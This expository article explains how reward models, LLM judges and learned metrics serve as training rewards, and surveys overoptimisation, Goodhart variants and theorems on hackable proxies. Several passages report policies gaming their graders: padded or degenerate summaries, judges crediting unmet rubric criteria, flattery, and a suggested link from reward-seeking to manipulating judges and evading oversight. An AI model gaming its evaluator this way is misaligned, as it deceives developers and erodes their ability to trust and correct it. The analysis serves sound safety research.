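# Learned evaluators as reward signals for language models: how they work and what can go wrong

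## What learned evaluators are and how their scores become rewards

A learned evaluator is a neural network that scores the quality of a text. Developers use these scores as rewards when training language models, mostly for qualities that ordinary programs cannot check, such as whether a summary is faithful or advice is useful.

In an early example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, such as a tenant's complaint that the landlord had not repaired a fridge that broke a month earlier (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). The model being trained is called the policy because it is a rule for choosing outputs. It generates a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A second network, fitted to people's choices between pairs of summaries, then scores the summary given the post. A high score means that people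 would probably like the summary. A third network estimates the score the policy could expect on that post. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the summary, and others like it, more likely if it scores above the estimate and less likely if it scores below. The only feedback the policy receives on the summary is this score, which doesn't identify what was good or bad about it.

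### Reward models

The scoring network in the Reddit case is a reward model, a network that developers train on comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They took a language model they had already tuned on human-written answers, removed its last layer, which normally gives a probability for every possible next token, and had the network output one number instead. Their team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons.

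Turning comparisons into scores requires a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1 point, the higher-scoring answer's chance is 73%. With a gap of 2 it is 88%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. When A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

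Only differences between scores therefore carry meaning. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, which is why both OpenAI teams shifted their scores until the human-written answers averaged zero. A score gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a wide gap. But if half the raters overlook a serious improvement and pick at random, the better answer wins 75% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of only about 1.1.

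The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of the labellers who produced its training data, and 69.6% for labellers whose data it was not trained on. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, which was only 72.6%.

### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model that is prompted to grade answers. The simplest kind needs no extra training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one as a baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their prompt tells the model to act as an expert evaluator and give a whole number from 1 to 10, which the training software rescales to between 0 and 1. The literature review in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a progression from simple prompting to judges that write out their reasoning or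 a critique before giving a score, and then to judges that developers train with reinforcement learning to grade more accurately.

Many judges now work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, separate rubrics from constitutions by how general they are: a constitution sets out principles for all prompts, while a rubric in the narrow sense lists what a good answer to one particular prompt, or one kind of prompt, should contain. The judge checks the criteria one by one, and the reward is a weighted share:

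reward = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

For example, one question in the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends a cautious 150 to begin with. The rubric has seven criteria. In the training runs that used this weighted sum, the two essential criteria (the right formula and the safe dose) had a weight of 1.0 each, the three important ones 0.7 each, the optional one 0.3, and the one about a pitfall, the danger of overcorrection, 0.9. The weights add up to 5.3. An answer could apply the formula properly, use the patient's data, note how severe the case is, and then recommend the full 780. It would meet three criteria worth 2.0 in all, for a reward of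 0.38 out of a maximum of 1. Yet the prompt the researchers gave the language model that wrote the rubrics describes an answer that lacks an essential item as invalid.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall grade, which worked better than the fixed sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks any criterion whose content it can extract from the answer and compare with a known target, and the judge grades the rest. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for V4 and used rubrics with a judge for tasks that are hard to verify. The judge is the policy itself, which learns to grade and to answer in the same training run.

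### Learned metrics

A learned metric is a network that researchers train to predict human quality ratings. Learned metrics came out of research on translation and summarisation, where people needed a quick way to tell which of two systems was better. COMET and BLEURT are the best known in translation. Researchers build a learned metric much as they build a reward model, by starting from a pretrained language model and fitting a single output number to human data, but the data are usually ratings on a scale and the task is narrow. The networks are often small. CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, has 550 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model.

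Although nobody designed these metrics for training, a training algorithm can use them exactly as it uses a reward model, because both are networks that return a number for a text.

### Two ways to optimise a score

The simpler method leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to one prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. The evaluator has no influence when n is 1, and its influence grows as n increases. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare evaluators. As they raised n, the summaries chosen by ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, stopped improving sooner and at a much lower quality than those chosen by reward models. The drawback of best-of-n is the extra computation, since the policy must generate n answers for each one the user sees.

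Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so the extra computation is needed only once, during training. The Reddit team used proximal policy optimisation, with an extra network that estimates the expected score. Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation, which doesn't need that network. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, drew 16 answers to each prompt and made each answer more or less likely depending on how its score compared with the rest of its group.

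Training for the score alone tends to carry the policy far from where it started, so developers subtract a penalty. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy samples, r(x, y) the evaluator's score and E the average over prompts and answers. The starting model is π₀. KL stands for the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made some answer 100 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty takes 0.46 off that answer's score. On the Bradley-Terry scale that is the gap for a 61% preference,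 which is not much of a brake. (The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula, which reweights the starting model's probabilities by the exponential of the score divided by β.)

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied it at each token to limit the damage from over-optimizing the score. In 2026, Shan and Shao gave the same objective for training with rubrics, with the rubric score replacing r.

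### When the score and the quality part ways

The score r is the proxy reward, the quantity that training raises. The true reward is the quality the developers want. For the fridge post, the true reward is how faithfully the summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary, and no formula computes that. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two rewards the proxy gap.

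To test how far the reward model's scores could diverge from human preferences, Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies against an early version of the model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Past a certain point, labellers liked them less and less while the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually high scores went with summaries that people disliked. A policy with a KL divergence of 250 produced a summary of the fridge post that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics used many of the same stock phrases, including the misspellings.

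Those stock phrases are an example of reward hacking, which is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward. Reward hacking can start well before overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. The final reward models in the Reddit project, for example, were biased towards length. When people edited a summary to make it better and shorter, the larger model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy could gain a little reward by padding its summaries and still be getting better at summarising overall.

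Overoptimisation also differs from overfitting, as the researcher Nathan Lambert explains in his course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so testing it on held-out examples reveals the problem. An overoptimised policy has become good at the wrong thing, so it scores well on new prompts too, and only a different measure will reveal the problem. Human comparison is the obvious choice, but it is expensive, so many experiments use a gold evaluator, a model that stands in for the true reward while the policy trains against another, usually smaller, evaluator.

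### Metrics and reward models grew up apart

Researchers in translation and summarisation had met this problem years before InstructGPT. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recounts how, from about 2016, they used reinforcement learning to raise scores such as BLEU in translation and ROUGE in summarisation. These scores count the words that a text shares with a reference, and the policies learned to produce the right words in disfluent text. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem, and researchers began to validate a metric against human ratings before trying it as a reward. BLEURT went through both steps between 2020 and 2021.

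Reward models descend from another line of work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents in games and simulated robotics, a method that became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues followed in 2018, and OpenAI's work on summaries in 2020. Gehrmann notes that the summarisation team compared their reward model with ROUGE but with none of the newer metrics. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues cites earlier work that used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue, and it reports the accuracy figures above. Gehrmann therefore overstates his case when he writes that it neither cites the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation nor evaluates its reward model.

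He supports his broader claim with citation counts. For each year from 2021 to 2025, he took up to 300 papers on evaluation metrics and up to 300 on reward models and looked up the works they cited, about 10,000 per field each year. He then sorted the cited works by keywords in their titles and abstracts. Less than 10% of all the citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of those in reward-model papers were to their own field. The keyword search must have missed some relevant citations, but the result was steady from year to year.

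Because of this separation, useful tools can be overlooked. On a set of hard translation comparisons from a benchmark for reward models, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric that nobody had included. For translation from English into Chinese, it picked the better version 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it scored 59% against GPT-4o's 77%, so small metrics are not a general substitute for models like GPT-4o. Warnings about risk have also been slow to spread, including one from the translation researchers Amrhein and Sennrich in 2022 against optimising towards a learned metric whose weaknesses are still unknown.

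### The argument for optimising now

Both sides of the debate over learned evaluators accept that the score is a proxy and that enough optimization pressure will make it unreliable. They disagree about whether developers can notice this in time and how much harm will have been done by then.

The argument for using learned evaluators is that without them, developers would have to give up on training models for most of what users ask for. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing an arithmetic answer with an answer key. No such program exists for most of what people value in a text. When Ouyang and colleagues had labellers sort prompts sent to OpenAI's models, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, the tasks easiest to mark, made up about 18%.

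Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy tries out, and human judgement is too scarce to supply them all directly. The training comparisons for the Reddit project took labellers thousands of hours. A network can score answers almost for free. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), an LLM judge graded eight answers to each of 32 prompts at each of 50 training steps. Grading these 12,800 answers on about seven criteria each cost about $12.

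In practice, moderate optimisation against a learned evaluator helps. People preferred the summaries of the smaller Reddit model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples. With rubrics as rewards, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, over training with a plain 1-to-10 judge. The same model gave the rewards and graded the test, which inflates the result, but the policies also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where the judge's preferences matter little. Lambert argues more generally that RLHF got its bad reputation from failures of style, and that careful preference tuning has since improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following in several open models.

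The last premise is that developers can repair errors as they appear. They can raise the KL penalty, stop a run early, or collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure can be repeated indefinitely in this way, although most of their own comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Developers who waited for a flawless evaluator would never start training, and the quickest way to find an evaluator's flaws is to train a policy against it and examine the results.

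### The argument for understanding biases first

The argument for caution starts from the fact that every evaluator makes errors, and its developers do not know all of them. A reward model combines accuracy, tone, safety and much else into one number, and it learns to do so from a limited sample of human choices. Gehrmann, who does not oppose learned evaluators, considers spurious correlations unavoidable and thinks a reward model that cannot be hacked is probably impossible.

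An evaluator's errors may be harmless when it is only used for measurement, but they become dangerous when a model is trained on its scores. The policy produces thousands of variations, and training reinforces those that score well, even when the score is a mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, 2026) reports this problem with GPT-4o-mini, the judge from the earlier rubric experiments. A panel of three stronger models checked the medical criteria that the judge began to credit during training. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, which is much lower but still means that the policy regularly received undeserved credit.

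Ordinary tests miss much of this. Developers usually check how often an evaluator agrees with people on a fixed set of texts, called the audit distribution. Training then moves the policy towards texts that are rare or absent in that set. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that the evaluator had few training examples of such texts and that superficial signs of quality dominate their scores. An evaluator can therefore pass its audit and still fail in use. Gehrmann finds support for this in the poor correlation between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the models trained with them.

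The final premise is that a policy may learn a general habit from exploiting its evaluator. A policy that earns reward by flattery may become sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Wang and colleagues draw on recent experiments to suggest that a model that picks up many small shortcuts may learn something more general, which is to treat the grader as separate from the task and to choose its behaviour according to its estimate of what the grader rewards. Their survey links this reward-seeking to deception and to the evasion of oversight. If the link holds, the repair that the other side counts on comes too late, because correcting the evaluator improves later scores but does not by itself remove a habit the policy has already acquired.

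## What the mathematics says about optimising an imperfect score

The standard training objective, the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best possible policy gives an answer y the probability

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Some algebra turns the objective for any policy π on that prompt into

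β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better than π*.

Under this formula, points the evaluator awards by mistake have the same effect as points awarded for real merit. Suppose the starting model puts a certain useless phrase into one answer in 10,000, and the evaluator wrongly adds 2 points to any answer that contains it. With β at 0.2, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^10, or about 22,000, and the phrase appears in 69% of answers. With β at 1, the odds grow only by a factor of e², about 7, and the phrase stays below 0.1%. The share changes abruptly with β, from 7% of answers at 0.3 to 98% at 0.15. It reaches half when β equals the bonus divided by the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 2/9.2, or about 0.22.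 A developer who doesn't know about the error can't calculate this threshold.

Real training may never reach that point, because a policy can only learn to use a phrase that it happens to produce. At the policy's initial rate, a run of 12,800 answers, like the small Autorubric demonstration, would produce this phrase about once. The formula therefore shows the direction in which optimisation pushes the policy, but not how far a given run will move it.

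### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be only 1.5 points better than average, so half the apparent gain is real. This evaluator would put 75% of random pairs of answers in the right order, and best-of-n with 16 answers would gain about 1.25 standard deviations of quality, compared with 1.77 for a perfect evaluator. More selection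 always helps in this model, which supports the premise that moderate optimisation against a flawed score is worthwhile. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The evaluator may have learned a simplification that works only over the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may change, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built to measure and the readings come out too low. The summaries ending in "pls halp" are plausibly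 an example of the first. *Embedded Agency* points out that the change can be sudden, so good results under light optimisation give little warning of it. This is a problem for the premise that developers can repair errors as they appear.

Causal Goodhart arises when score and quality are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives an example in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising its score then makes answers longer without making them more informative.

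Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own aims that acts on the metric, such as a policy that writes to manipulate its judge. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulation of the judge as one of four classes of reward hacking. The cautious side's last premise, that a policy may learn a general habit of exploiting its evaluator, is closest to this form. The theorems below cannot test that premise because they treat a policy as a set of probabilities and do not represent what it has learned about its evaluator.

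### Rare but enormous errors

How bad regressional Goodhart can get depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether excessive optimisation is useless for the true goal (the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law).

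Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) conclude in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose the chance that the evaluator overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur in one in a billion of the starting model's answers. If a policy produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million points in one answer out of 100,000, the average rises by the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003. With light tails, a similar gain requires a much larger divergence. If the chance of an error above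 t were e^(−t), producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers would raise the average by about 10 points at a divergence of about 10.

If quality has a light tail, a policy almost identical to the starting model has almost the same average quality, so nearly all of the 15 points are error. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score, a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and no more true quality than the starting model. In the exact solution, Z(x) is then infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

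The theorem supports the premise that optimisation finds and amplifies errors, and it shows that the KL penalty, a commonly cited safeguard, can fail to prevent this. But it proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise both the score and the divergence. The score also cannot grow without limit if it is bounded, as rubric rewards between 0 and 1 are, although a bounded score can still favour a useless phrase.

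The available measurements are mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one in 1% of its answers would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 points. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the results may not hold for evaluators trained since.

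Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and if quality has no upper limit. Without independence, this result can fail. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of all the others. It is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. Yet answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, those above 2 an average of 0.57, and those above 3 only 0.34, because the highest scores go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs back towards 1 but no higher, rather than going to 0 as the paper states. Kwa and colleagues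 use this general sort of dependence to explain the falling true reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

A developer might avoid these problems with a score that is incomplete but never misleading. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) work out when such a score can exist. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

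Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Counting each room as 1 is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth 2.5.

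The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but language models choose their answers at random, which makes the requirement much stricter. For example, suppose three possible answers have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and an evaluator scores them 0, 2 and 3. The evaluator ranks the answers perfectly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 2 and a true value of 1, while one that picks the worst or the best with equal probability averages 1.5 on both measures. Training that moved a policy from the second behaviour to the first would raise the score and lower the true value. Scores from pairwise comparisons are exposed to this problem because the gaps between them do not measure differences in quality.

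Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all small changes to its probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, are allowed, because both sets contain open sets.

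For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. This case covers a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment, adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies must not all be blends of the same two patterns of behaviour. The theorem establishes only that such a proxy exists, and the proof uses the true reward to construct it.

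These results support the premise that every evaluator has errors that training could exploit, but they do not establish that training will exploit them or that much will be lost. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts every pair of policies that the score and the true reward rank in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to move between them. It also counts harmless cases in which a policy with a low score is excellent. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. There is also a technical gap, because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts. The policies it can represent therefore need not contain an open set, and for infinite sets without one, either outcome is possible. Skalse and colleagues make the fairly moderate recommendation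 to train a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validate it before deployment.

### Why a low test error is not enough

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that small evaluator errors on the audit distribution do not guarantee small errors under the optimised policy.

An evaluator might score all but one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers exactly right. The exception is worthless, but the evaluator overrates it by a full point on a scale from 0 to 1, which ranks it above every other answer. The average squared error is 0.0001, so the root-mean-square error is 0.01, which most people would consider excellent. Best-of-n returns the worthless answer whenever it is among the n sampled, which happens 0.16% of the time with 16 answers and 63% of the time with 10,000.

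Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem about every method that selects answers with an imperfect reward model. They measure its average squared error ε² on answers from the starting model. They also define a coverage coefficient C, which is large when a good policy relies on answers that the starting model rarely gives. If the good policy always gives one particular answer, C is 1 divided by the starting model's probability of that answer. For any selection method, they prove, there is a combination of true reward and reward model with this error for which the loss in true reward, compared with the good policy, is at least

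¼ · √(C · ε²)

If the typical error is 0.01 and C is 16, this floor is 0.01. If C is 10,000, the floor rises to 0.25, a quarter of the scale, although the measured error is the same. Unlimited computation would not lower the floor, because the missing information is about answers that the error measurement barely covered.

This supports the premise that ordinary tests miss the errors that matter. Anyone who uses a fixed set of texts to certify that a bias has been repaired faces the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value. But their lower bound assumes that the errors fall in the worst possible places. Actual errors may be more evenly spread, and the paper cites work in which language models had good coverage of desirable answers on standard tasks. A selection method that is more cautious about rare answers can also match the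 best guarantee available, and its performance does not deteriorate however many answers it draws.

### When improvement can be guaranteed

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require less of a good proxy than Skalse and colleagues do. The score need only correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the score in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start.

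One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as every car drives like a human. A policy trained to maximise speed learns to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely. Speed did correlate with short journey times under human driving, but human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour contained no evidence about what would happen if a car did.

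If training stays near familiar behaviour, a guarantee is possible. Let r be the correlation between score and true reward under the starting policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [score gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The last symbol stands for the chi-squared divergence, an alternative to KL that averages π/π₀ − 1 instead of the logarithm of π/π₀. It penalises outputs that were rare under the starting model far more heavily than KL does. In the useless phrase example, the policy that uses the phrase in 69% of answers has a KL divergence of 5.7 from the starting model and a chi-squared divergence of about 4,700.

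The theorem supports the claim that moderate optimisation is safe, and it shows how moderate that may have to be. The earlier evaluator, whose score is half noise, has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. If training raises its average score by 0.7 standard deviations with the least possible change to the distribution, quality is guaranteed to rise by about 0.2 and actually rises by 0.5. By a rise of 1.1 in the score, the guarantee has disappeared, although quality would continue to improve. A correlation of 0.9 extends the guaranteed range to about 1.65. The guarantee is overly cautious in this benign case because the theorem allows for errors of every shape.

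Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound can never rise above zero. In addition, the correlation is unknown because nobody observes the true reward, though developers could estimate the correlation from human ratings of the starting model's answers. An audit on a fixed distribution is useful for making this estimate, provided that the policy is then penalised by chi-squared divergence for moving away from that distribution during training.

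It is less clear how much the choice of penalty matters for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues ran a simulation with a large reward model as the gold evaluator, in which the starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while the best KL setting reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared setting 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between repeated KL runs. For agents that act over many steps, it matters more whether the penalty compares individual actions or the situations the policy reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on individual actions generally cannot provide their guarantee in such settings, so the penalty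 has to apply to the situations the policy reaches.

### How much optimisation the data can support

All of these results assume a fixed evaluator, but developers can improve it by buying more comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates how much further this lets them usefully optimise.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The developer has M pairwise comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain in true reward then cannot exceed

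σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each part of the minimum is a separate limit. A policy that can move at most K away from the starting model cannot raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K). The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of many normal draws rises very slowly as the number of draws grows.

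If p is 1%, the gain is limited to 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons, 3.9σ with 100,000 and 4.5σ with a million. The useful KL budget rises from 5.3 to 7.6 to 9.9, or by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in data. Divergence beyond that budget cannot raise the limit, and with a flawed evaluator it adds risk. To double the limit, a developer who had compared 200 relevant responses would need about 1.6 billion. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, so the slow growth is not merely the result of a loose proof.

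The test of this prediction used a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold evaluator and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, and best-of-n used up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form, in which peak true reward grows with the square root of log M, fitted with an R² of 0.992. Growth with the square root of M fitted much worse, at 0.803. Plain log M reached 0.990, which is statistically indistinguishable from the predicted form, though the prediction fitted better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore firmer than the evidence for the exact formula.

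This result gives mixed support to the case for optimising now. Even a modest set of comparisons supports a substantial gain, and a developer can work out roughly when to stop. But the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. It lacks information but has no systematic bias, so optimising further against it neither helps nor harms. The theory doesn't cover a reward model that has learned to favour length or flattery, and if the people making the comparisons share that preference, more of their data will reinforce it. The proof also assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Optimists rely on collecting fresh comparisons of the current policy's best-scoring answers, which breaks that assumption. This could do considerably better than the formula allows, but Aouad and colleagues leave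 that case to future work.

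## Tests with human raters

The theorems assume that the true reward is known. In practice, human judgement is the closest measure of it, and developers often support a training method by showing that people approve of the trained model's answers more often. Approval can rise because the model does better work, because it presents its work better, or because its errors have become harder to find.

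When every answer is either right or wrong, a simple formula separates these possibilities. Let c be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that raters accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

approval = c · a + (1 − c) · f

Suppose a model gets 50% of its answers right, and raters approve 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 55%. It rises to 61% if the model starts getting 70% of its answers right, but also if raters approve 82% of the right answers, perhaps because the explanations are clearer, or 52% of the wrong ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers need something besides the approval rate, such as an answer key, specialists' count of the model's errors, or an adjustment for length and tone.

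### Early gains in summaries and instruction-following

People preferred the Reddit summaries written by OpenAI's models partly because the models had learned to write longer ones, which cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rate of their larger model (6.7 billion parameters) against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only on examples.

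The rest of the lead seems to come from better summaries. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the models trained on human feedback did better on all four, especially coverage. The larger model got the top overall mark for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human-written ones. These ratings are fairly trustworthy because a rater can compare a summary of at most 48 tokens with a short post in a minute or two.

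Raters also caught the failure when the team optimised too far, but a rater can reject a summary that ends in "pls halp" without reading carefully.

In an earlier project by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered poor, and they liked summaries that copied sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

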